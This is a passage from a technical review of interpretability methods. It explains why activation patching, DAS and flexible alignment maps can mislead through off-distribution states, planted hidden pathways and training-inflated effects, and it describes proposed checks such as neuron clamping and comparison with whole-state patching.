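Makelov and colleagues expect to find these directions in any feed-forward layer between a component that writes a concept to the residual stream and one that reads it. W can usually write in any direction of the residual stream, so the layer will contain a direction that can produce the effect. The concept can also usually still be detected linearly in the hidden units, including in the null space. Their measurements on GPT-2 support both conditions, but they demonstrate the whole effect only for name position and facts. More experiments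 could show how common these directions are.

The two groups also disagree about what it means for a network to use a direction, and more patching results would not settle this. Wu and colleagues point out that one can describe the three-unit network as computing x − x + x. The sum of the first two units contributes x, their difference contributes −x, and the third unit contributes x. If the input is 1, patching in the sum from an input of −1 gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, while patching in the difference gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. On this description, the network copies its input through both the sum and the third unit, and patching the sum reveals a real contribution that the difference normally cancels.

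Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this example. They show that a rotation of the hidden layer can turn the sum of the first two units into the single unit carrying the signal. The same rotation makes the original third unit a mixture of a disconnected unit and a dormant one. The network gives the same output for every input under either description.

In GPT-2, a rotation that exchanged the roles in this way would have to mix the feed-forward layer's hidden units with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues object that attention heads and feed-forward layers seem to do different kinds of work, so keeping them separate gives simpler explanations. They admit the −8% result for the whole layer cannot rule out cancellation inside it, but they doubt that networks often contain strong features that cancel almost exactly.

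That last argument is weaker than it looks, because cancelling pairs are easy to construct. Whenever a layer contains a disconnected direction that tracks the concept and a dormant one that could produce the effect, their sum and difference will cancel. The random-weight control is a better reason to doubt that such pairs are part of what the network learned. The random layer also contains directions that track name position and cancel on ordinary inputs, so if that is enough for a layer to "use" name position, a layer can use it without any training.

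## Edited states the network never produces

The misleading patch in GPT-2 relied on a direction in the feed-forward layer that ordinary inputs barely use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and three colleagues at Stanford University studied how edits push networks into off-distribution states and when this matters. They found that three common methods produce such states, and they gave a geometric reason to expect them when a researcher combines parts of two states.

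### Combining two ordinary states

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and ordinary inputs produce states throughout a disc of radius r around the origin but none outside it. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the disc's edge. Copying the first entry of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r. Ordinary inputs can produce either entry's value, but none produces both together.

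Grant and colleagues prove that every possible patch stays within the set of ordinary states only if that set includes every combination of the values each entry takes. If a combination were missing, a researcher could build it by copying in one entry at a time, and one of those patches would leave the set. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. DAS rotates the axes before it patches, so the set would have to be a box along the rotated axes.

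The theorem shows only that some patches leave the region. In the disc, copying the first entry of (0.5r, 0) into (0, 0.5r) gives a state about 0.71r from the centre, which is still inside. Grant and colleagues therefore measured what three methods do in language models.

The first was mean-difference patching, which adds to a hidden state the difference between the average states of two groups of inputs. They used it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to change which entity the model associates with which attribute. They also replaced 2,000 of the model's hidden states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. For DAS, they took 1,000 patched states from an earlier study's task about prices.

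They compared edited and natural states using the earth mover's distance, which treats two sets of points as piles of earth and finds the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn one pile into the other. Two samples of natural states also differ a little, so they subtracted a baseline distance between natural states. Edited states diverged from natural ones with all three methods, even when the edits reliably changed the output as intended.

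These distances do not show how much the later layers respond to the difference. They are also hard to compare across methods because the tasks and layers differed. For mean-difference patching, the distance did not always match how unnatural the states looked when plotted.

Larger edits are also common. Grant and colleagues cite patching experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used steering vectors 77 times as long as the median natural change in one model and 26 times as long in another.

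### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it does not affect the later computation, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in situations the experiment does not test.

The simplest harmless edit is a change in the null space of the next layer's weights. Another is a change to the input of a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Changing that input from −1 to −5 leaves the output at zero, even if no ordinary input to the network produces −5. An edit can also be harmless when later layers depend only on the sign of an entry. The entry's size may normally rise and fall with another entry, so a patch can create a combination that never occurs normally, but the output stays the same as long as the sign is right.

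For the pernicious case, they built a small network that reads a state with four entries, h₁ to h₄, through three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this vector to each B state.

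| State | Entries | Units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, first, after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second, after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

The edit changes both answers to A, a success rate of 100%. But the first edited state gets its score entirely from unit 3, which is zero for all four natural states. The second has the same unit values as a natural A state. The same vector can therefore work through a normally inactive unit on one input and a normally active unit on another.

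Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. For the first edited state, that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the effect disappears. They take this to confirm that the divergence caused the effect. However, the second edited state has the same nearest mixture, so its effect disappears too, although it never activated unit 3. The check shows that both edits depend on an unusual state, but not that only one uses a hidden pathway.

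They extend the network to show how an edit can pass a test and still change behaviour elsewhere. A third class, C, now has the score

unit 3 + v − 1

where v depends on the context. For the first edited state, A scores 0.25 and C scores v − 0.5. (B also scores 0.25, but ties go to A.) The network answers A when v is 0, as intended, but C when v is 1. Without the edit, it would answer B in both contexts, and C would win only if v exceeded 1.25. An experiment that kept v at 0 would miss this. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in several and reporting any divergence outside the null space.

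Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. In slides for a talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues contrast "a computational pathway that does X" with "the computational pathway that does X". The first edit above is good evidence that unit 3 can produce A, but bad evidence that unit 3 is how the network recognises A. Someone who only wants to control the output may not care about the difference.

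The same is true of changes in the null space. If a layer computes h₁ − h₂, adding 1 to both entries does not change the result. The edit does not affect a claim about the layer's output, but it could undermine a claim about how the layer computes that output, because it changes each entry's contribution.

### Keeping edits close to natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent loss to DAS training. DAS normally trains a patch only to produce the right output. The new loss also trains it to produce the hidden state that an ordinary input would have produced. For a patch that should make the subject of a past-tense sentence plural, the target would be the average hidden state over real past-tense sentences with plural subjects.

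If h′ is the edited state and c is the target, the loss is

½‖h′ − c‖² − ½(h′·c)/(‖h′‖‖c‖)

The first term penalises the distance between them, and the second penalises differences in their direction. Grant and colleagues multiply this loss by a weight and add it to the usual DAS loss. On the price task, small weights reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange accuracy. The data set contained few inputs with the exact values needed for the targets, so the researchers had to generate new ones.

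They tested a modified loss that compares only the parts of the states along the directions that carry the variables. The test used artificial states with ten classes, arranged in a two-by-five grid and padded with 16 entries of noise. DAS had a distance of 0.032 when trained only on behaviour and 0.007 when trained only on the modified loss. Accuracy alone would hardly have distinguished the two sets of edits, at 99.7% and 99.88% respectively.

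The difference mattered more when the edits were trained on closely spaced classes and tested on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Edits trained with the new loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the new classes fell by about 3.4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in distance, and distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. The runs used different losses, though, so distance may not have caused all of the drop.

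A network may not handle an average of its natural states normally. In the four-entry example, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network does not classify as A. A loss that pulls edits towards this average would pull them away from the intended answer. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that their loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

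Other methods learn the shape of the natural states instead of averaging them. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), Luo, Feng and colleagues train a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators) on hidden states and use it to make steered states more natural. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes edits that follow a curved surface fitted to natural states. If natural states lay on a circle, these edits would move around it, while ordinary steering would cut straight across.

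All of these methods try to make the edited state look natural at the point of the edit. This helps only if natural-looking edits are less likely to work through hidden pathways. That is hard to check in an ordinary network because nobody knows which edits work through hidden pathways.

### Pathways planted on purpose

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, get around this by adding hidden pathways to existing language models, so they can switch the pathways off and see which successful edits stop working. Their work is a single preprint from September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

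The experiments used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to about 7 billion parameters. One task was subject-verb agreement, as in the earlier BERT experiments. In the other, the model continued sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The experiments included only pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly by a clear margin.

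Each planted unit reads the input to a feed-forward layer along some direction u and computes

ReLU(u·x − b)

They set b slightly above the highest reading on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is zero on all of those prompts and the model's answers do not change. Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 1 and never exceed 3, and b is 3.4. An edit that pushes the reading to 4.4 gives the unit a value of 1, which changes the logit difference between the two answers by about 3.

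They planted 24 units at a time. Half used directions along which natural states vary a lot, so an edit could activate them by moving too far in an ordinary direction. The other half used directions along which natural states hardly vary, as in the example from Makelov and colleagues. There were four families of pathway:

- Silent pathways are new units that change the output directly.
- Hijack pathways drive one existing neuron that already affects the answer.
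- Distributed pathways spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

The in-range family is the hardest to detect. Grant and colleagues give a simple example of an unusual combination, with the output

h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On ordinary inputs, h₁ and h₂ are equal, so their effects on the output cancel. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only the second entry of the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which changes the output to −1 even though h₃ and h₄, which normally decide it, have not changed. Each entry in the edited state has an ordinary value, but the network never produces this combination because h₁ and h₂ differ. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation of this kind unlikely in real networks.

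Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. The edits included whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and several versions of DAS, and many were scaled up to several times their normal size. For each edit, they compared the logit difference with the pathways on and off. They call an edit a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer only when the pathways are on. They call an edit pathway-dominated if the planted units supply more than half of the winning margin.

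For example, suppose the margin for the intended answer is 4 with the pathways on. If it is −1 with them off, the edit is a wrong-mechanism success. If it is 1 with them off, the edit still works but is pathway-dominated, because the planted units supplied 3 of the 4 points of margin.

### Natural-looking edits can be wrong

Liu and Chen first tested whether an edited state's distance from natural states could identify the edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. One measure was the distance to the nearest natural state. Another, local-PCA distance, was the distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural states.

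The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success is farther from natural states than a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing gives 0.5, and neither measure exceeded 0.62 for any model, task or family. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

They suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the answer, while a genuine success often requires a larger one. The mix of edits probably contributes, because the researchers deliberately exaggerated some of the genuine successes. A different mix might bring the scores closer to 0.5, but that would still be no reason to trust an edit because its state looks natural.

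Distance was more informative when the test included unsuccessful edits and the task was to find pathway-dominated ones, with the same two measures scoring 0.53–0.84. But researchers draw conclusions about mechanisms mainly from successful edits, where distance did worst.

Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 among successful edits. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, already uses it to classify patches. It flags a patched state if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2, then calls the patch pernicious if it has at least a tenth of the original effect. For normally distributed states, the average squared distance equals the number of dimensions, so an ordinary state with 768 entries would have a distance of about 28. Unless the library rescales the distance, the rule would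 flag almost every natural state, and the label would depend mainly on the size of the effect.

Grant and colleagues proposed a test that also considers behaviour. It finds the part of an edited state that lies off the local surface, adds it to other natural states, and checks whether their outputs change. This avoids false alarms from changes that have no effect on later layers. In a small artificial network, with thresholds set to catch 90% of the pernicious edits, the distance measures also flagged 93–100% of harmless null-space changes, while this test flagged 4%. But the test was inconsistent in the language models, where it scored 0.23–0.87 among successful edits.

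### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen propose checking what happens after the edit instead. Their test asks how much of the decision depends on neurons taking values that they do not take when the model gives the same answer naturally. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and group the runs by answer. For each later feed-forward neuron at the final token, record the range that contains the middle 99.8% of its values in each group.
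2. Run the model with the edit and record its answer and the logit difference.
3. Run it again with the same edit, but clamp each later neuron to its range for that answer. If a value is too high or too low, move it to the nearest end of the range. Work through the layers in order, so that each layer receives the clamped values from earlier ones.
4. Measure how much of the margin for the answer disappears, and divide by the model's median margin on natural prompts.

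Suppose the median natural margin is 3. If the edited run has a margin of 4 and clamping reduces it to 1, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, whereas it would be 0 if clamping had no effect. The test requires natural prompts but no examples of edits known to be right or wrong.

In the four-entry network, unit 3 is always 0 on natural A states, so clamping sets it to 0 and removes the first edited state's entire score. Clamping leaves the second edited state unchanged because all three of its units have ordinary values.

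The table gives the AUROC for identifying wrong-mechanism successes. "Visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed families, in which individual neurons leave their natural ranges. The last column gives results for a version that first moves each later layer's activations to a local surface fitted to natural runs.

| Model and task | Local-PCA distance, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
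|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
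| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Clamping scored 0.82–1.00 on the visible families, far better than distance, partly because of how the researchers labeled the edits. A silent unit is always zero on natural prompts, so clamping switches it off, which is almost the same operation they used for labeling. Liu and Chen therefore treat the visible families as a sanity check and the in-range family as the real test.

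On in-range pathways, clamping scored only 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models, as expected, because the test detects neurons outside their ranges and these pathways keep every neuron inside. Adding the projection helped in most cases because it can detect unusual combinations of neuron values, but no method was reliably better than chance on the gender task in Qwen.

The exact scores are also uncertain. Each is an average over configurations, and for GPT-2 on agreement the visible families had only 14–27 wrong-mechanism successes each. When Liu and Chen pooled the GPT-2 gender results instead of averaging them, clamping scored 0.68–0.77 on the visible families. When they reran one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and clamping's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Clamping did much better than local-PCA distance in both runs.

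### DAS takes the planted route

DAS may find a planted pathway more easily than the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen tested this by training DAS with the visible pathways in place. The first column of numbers gives DAS's success rate on the gender task, and the others give the share of successes that were pathway-dominated.

| Model | DAS success, gender | Pathway-dominated, gender | Pathway-dominated, agreement |
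|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 87–91% | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 70–78% | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 70–85% | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33–39% | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the gender task, 81–100% of DAS's successes came mostly from units that the original model did not contain. GPT-2 had a strong natural signal for agreement, and DAS mostly used it. DAS used in-range pathways less often, and they accounted for 6–25% of its successes on the gender task.

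Even a direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model could activate the pathways when the researchers scaled up the patch. On the gender task, 39–63% of the successful scaled-up patches in the Pythia models worked mainly through these pathways. The direction may have described the model's own mechanism well, even where the larger edit relied on the pathways instead.

Liu and Chen also trained a restricted version of DAS that could not use the 32 directions along which the edited layer's states varied most, or the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. This should have kept it from using most of the genuine signal. In GPT-2, it still succeeded on 12–26% of gender examples with visible pathways, and all of those successes were pathway-dominated.

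These figures measure what DAS does when a convenient shortcut exists, not how often trained networks contain one. Liu and Chen also made their shortcuts powerful: a planted unit could change the logit difference by 3 as soon as a reading went one standard deviation past its threshold, and they kept prompts with natural margins as small as 1.

Liu and Chen could steer DAS away from the shortcuts by penalising unusual activity in later layers. Unlike the counterfactual latent loss, this penalty is not applied to the edited state itself. On GPT-2's gender task, it reduced the pathway-dominated share from 98.5–100% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. It did not solve the problem for restricted DAS, where at least 92% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. Penalising the shortcut does not help if DAS cannot reach the genuine signal. They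 have tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

### Looking for the same signs in unmodified models

Without planted pathways, researchers can't label the edits, but they can still run the clamping test. Liu and Chen counted the successful edits that scored above 1, which means clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits from whole-state patching, mean-difference patching or DAS scored above 1. These methods produced almost no such edits in Qwen either.

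Restricted DAS had a success rate of 24–33% in Pythia-6.9B, depending on the task, when the researchers excluded only the direction DAS had found and one main direction of variation. However, none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The researchers suggest that the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions, which fits Wu and colleagues' argument that information can be distributed. A success outside the expected directions is therefore not necessarily false.

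The result was different in Qwen. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 successful restricted DAS edits scored above 1 when DAS excluded one main direction, and 47 of 155 did when it excluded four. On the gender task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All the edits that scored above 1 were at the final token in layer 20, and they pushed neurons that are active on natural prompts outside their usual ranges.

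Liu and Chen call these cases candidates. Clamping can make later components compensate, as ablation does, so the test may overstate how much a decision depends on the unusual activity. The share of about 30% also counts only successful edits. Restricted DAS changed the agreement answer on only 6% of examples, so the candidates make up about 2% of all attempts.

Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways, where they knew which edits had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. It caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways. The low counts in unmodified models are therefore good evidence that standard edits on these tasks rarely depend on individual neurons leaving their natural ranges.

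The threshold caught at most 2.6% of wrong-mechanism successes that used in-range pathways, and none of the 836 for agreement in Pythia-6.9B. The test also found no cases on that task in the unmodified model, but it could have found none even if every successful edit had worked through an unusual combination of ordinary values. It also clamps only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so it could miss a hidden pathway that runs through attention heads or other positions.

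## Learned edits that do more than the whole state

DAS learns which part of a hidden state to patch, and patching only that part often changes the output more than patching the whole state. This is puzzling because the whole state includes that part. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask whether the extra effect comes from the network or from training the edit.

One of their examples is CausalGym (Arora and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks. It scores a method by how far its patches shift the odds from one answer to another. At every published model size, DAS scored a median of 2.1–3.1 times as high as whole-state patching. The released code swapped the token positions of the two inputs, which affected 19 of the tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS still beat whole-state patching in all 90 comparisons, while the other methods did so in only 76 of 600.

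Another example is a direction for sentiment that Tigges and colleagues (2024) trained in Pythia-1.4B. Patching it at every position of a layer scored 109.8%, although copying the whole layer gives exactly 100%. This evidence is weaker because the original excess may have been noise. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code, they got 114.7%, with an uncertainty band from 85.0% to 137.4%. The direction in GPT-2's residual stream that passed the checks of Makelov and colleagues also had a larger effect than the whole state.

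On RAVEL, patching a learned part of the state beat patching the whole state because the patch also had to leave a city's other attributes unchanged. CausalGym doesn't have this requirement. Its patches only have to make the model behave as if it had received the other input.

### How a part can exceed the whole

Suppose that changing the input moves a hidden state by Δ = (3, −1), and that the output rises by 1 for each unit of increase in either entry, so its gradient is w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state changes the output by 3 − 1 = 2. Copying only the first entry changes it by 3, or 150% of the whole effect, because this leaves out the second entry's effect of −1.

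The same arithmetic works for any direction d of length 1. A patch along d has the effect

(w·d)(d·Δ)

and the effects along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w·Δ, the effect of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this holds to first order, meaning that it ignores the curvature of the network's response. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts have a negative total effect.

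This negative effect depends on how one divides the state, so it need not come from a second concept that opposes the first. In the example, the same change in the same network can be divided in different ways. Along (0.71, 0.71), the patch has an effect of 2, and the perpendicular direction contributes nothing. Along (0.97, 0.23), the effect is 3.24, the largest that any single direction can have, and the perpendicular direction contributes −1.24.

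An example from the paper shows why the direction with the largest effect need not be the cleanest. Suppose that changing the input changes the state by (1, 0), and the gradient is still (1, 1). Only the first entry differs between the inputs, and patching it has an effect of 1, the same as patching the whole state. But patching along the direction halfway between the change and the gradient has an effect of 1.21. This patch also moves the second entry by 0.35, although changing the input does not move it. If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, the output does not depend on the entry that changes. Patching the whole state then has no effect, while patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this combination of a disconnected and a dormant direction.

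In general, the best direction lies halfway between the change and the gradient. If θ is the angle between them, its effect divided by that of the whole state is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

This ratio is 1.5 at 60° and about 3.4 at 80°. A training method that rewards only larger effects will push toward this direction, whether or not it corresponds to a concept.

### Changing only the loss

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how much of the excess comes from training by changing only the loss that DAS minimises and keeping the edit, the data and the starting directions the same. The usual loss, cross-entropy, falls as the intended answer becomes more probable. If the network gives that answer a probability of 0.6 when run on the second input, an edit that raises the probability to 0.9 has a lower loss than one that reproduces 0.6, so training favours an effect larger than the network's own.

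The alternative loss was the squared difference between the edit's effect and the total effect, which is the change in output from replacing the whole input. The first experiment compared the two losses at the last hidden state before the output. Everything that affects the answer passes through this state, so copying all of it gives exactly the total effect. The experiment covered 1,168 combinations of model and task, using fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

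With cross-entropy, the DAS effect exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of these cases. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. With squared error, the median distance from the total effect was 3.0%.

The geometry also predicted how large the excess could be. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the average change and the output's gradient was 79.7°, which allows an effect about 3.3 times that of the whole state. Predictions from this angle, made before training any direction, came within a median of 2.1–5.6% of the largest effect found, depending on the model. (These figures leave out Gemma-2-9B, which limits the size of its logits.)

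Whole-state patching would be too low a standard if changing the noun pushed the output in the opposite direction from changing its number, because DAS could then exceed the whole state by isolating number correctly. Many of CausalGym's agreement pairs change both, for example from "minister" to "senators". Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs in which only the number changed. The median effect of DAS on these pairs was 1.20–2.14 times the total effect, almost the same as the 1.17–2.09 on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. They acknowledge that the number-only pairs still cannot separate number from other features of the plural form.

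The results differed on a few tasks. In the indirect object task with twenty possible names, none of the single directions found exceeded the total effect when patched, because different answers depend on different directions. DAS exceeded it in every model when allowed to patch 16 or more directions.

The experiment earlier in the network covered six models with up to 1 billion parameters. It tested 18,221 sites that the change of input reached, where a site is one part of the sentence at one layer. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. The median excess over all the sites was 11% of the total effect.

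Using the total effect as the target for the squared error hardly helped here, leaving a median excess of 9%. Most sites carry only part of the total effect, so the loss trains an edit at one site to produce an effect that normally comes from several. Using the effect of whole-state patching at the same site as the target instead brought the learned effect close to that target.

Training with a loss aimed at a particular effect can be expected to produce roughly that effect. The result shows that the size of a learned effect depends heavily on the training target, but not that the new directions are better. In the (3, −1) example, patching along the change and patching along the gradient both have an effect of exactly 2, although the two directions are about 63° apart. A loss that depends only on how close the effect is to 2 would therefore be the same for both directions.

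Patching along a single direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state even when the direction isn't trained. Outside the indirect object tasks, patching along the average difference between the two classes gave 0.88 times the summed effect of the whole state, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times, as the geometry would suggest.

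### Effects where whole-state patching finds none

At 4,630 sites, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer. DAS had a significant positive effect at 4,300 of these sites. Most were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect, but one in ten exceeded 43%.

Much of the effect came through attention. How much a head attends to a position depends partly on a score computed from the state there, and that score has its own gradient. If the change between the inputs is orthogonal to this gradient, copying the whole state leaves the score the same. Editing along a learned direction can still raise the score, by moving the state partly along the change and partly along the gradient. This is the same calculation as the one with the gradient (0, 1), with an attention score as the output.

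Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by holding all later attention patterns at their values from the unedited run. Fixing the patterns removed 75% of DAS's summed effect at the sites where whole-state patching showed no effect. Across all sites, it removed 58% of DAS's excess effect but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

Liu and Chen's clamping test could easily miss these edits, because it does not directly restrict attention. The edits also don't have to be large, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the full change between the two states.

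The first-order theory is less accurate inside the network than at the last state. It predicted only roughly which sites would have the largest excess, and at 4,894 sites at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. The comparison with whole-state patching doesn't depend on the theory, because the researchers measured both effects directly.

### A three-step check

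Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect alongside that of whole-state patching, which involves no training:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same site, with an uncertainty interval. Use either the site's effect alone or what it adds to a patch of one other part of the sentence, whichever is larger on the training pairs.
2. Divide the learned effect by this effect. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
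3. If only the learned effect is clearly above zero, do not take it as evidence that the network uses the site.

In each case, the researcher should also repeat the learned patch with attention frozen. The check uses no gradients and takes at most five patched runs per test pair.

The table shows its results on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first three rows use the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", patched from a version with "vile" and "hated" instead. The last row uses the final word of "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". All effects are multiples of the total effect, averaged over the test pairs for each sentence template.

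| Site | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | at most 0.04 | – | 0.43 |

Whole-state patching (the second column of numbers) has a larger effect at "sweet" in layer 2 than at "cherished" in layer 10, while DAS gives the opposite order. Freezing attention removes nearly all of DAS's effect at "cherished", but not its effect at the last state, because no attention layer follows that state. The last row shows that a learned edit can have an effect at an apparently unused site without depending much on attention.

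The check would have flagged the misleading direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer, because copying the whole layer did not lower the logit difference. But passing the check does not show that a direction represents the right concept. In the three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues used to explain the problem, the misleading direction has the same effect as the whole state, so its ratio is 1. The better-supported direction in GPT-2's residual stream has a ratio of 1.14. A ratio above 1 is a reason not to interpret the size of an effect, but it does not by itself make the direction wrong.

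Whole-state patching can also miss real contributions. If three positions each carry enough information for the answer, patching one or two of them may change nothing. The check includes at most one other part of the sentence, so it would show no effect at any of the three. The conclusion in the third step is therefore only that the learned effect is not evidence of use, and the network may still use the site.

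### Flexible maps can fit any algorithm

The edits so far patch along straight directions, which DAS finds by rotating the hidden state. But causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, allows any reversible function in place of the rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on this function, called the alignment map, one can match essentially any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

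- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption sounds demanding, but Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy it with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.

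The proof works by numbering the inputs and choosing a map that writes each input's number into every entry of its new representation. Suppose the algorithm decides whether p and q are both true. In input 3 only q is true, and in input 4 both are. The map turns their hidden states into (3, 3) and (4, 4), and the researcher declares that the first entry stands for p. This is allowed because the input's number determines whether p is true.

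Patching p from input 4 into input 3 gives (4, 3), a combination that no ordinary input produces, so the researcher can choose which hidden state the reversed map returns for it. The algorithm outputs "true" for this combination, since p is true in input 4 and q is true in input 3, so she picks any unused hidden state for which the network also outputs "true". She does the same for every other combination. She will never run out of hidden states, because uncountably many produce each output and there are only countably many combinations.

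The patched network gives the algorithm's answer every time, but only because the map contains a table of those answers. The network had to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output, but it did not have to compute p or q separately. All the new combinations also lead to off-distribution states, so perfect interchange intervention accuracy can depend entirely on states that the network never produces without intervention.

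### Random networks pass the test

The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. One task, which Geiger and colleagues had used to test DAS, was to compare two pairs of items. With a rotation, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer of a small network, which suggested that the separate comparisons were no longer accessible there. With the flexible map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the choice of map.

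They also tried the indirect object task with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. A flexible map aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with all of the models before training, when their weights were random. The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they cannot solve the task. The most flexible map had near-perfect accuracy throughout the largest model's training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

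Researchers can therefore test an alignment map by training the same map on a network with random weights. If it is just as accurate there, its accuracy on the trained network is no evidence of what that network learned. Makelov and colleagues used the same reasoning in their random-weight control. Higher accuracy on the trained network would not be enough to show what it learned, though, because training might simply have made the inputs easier to tell apart.

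### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

The usual defence against an overly flexible method is to test it on new examples. Sutter and colleagues did this, and all the accuracies above are for held-out data. The random Pythia models passed this test even though none of the test sentences had appeared in training.

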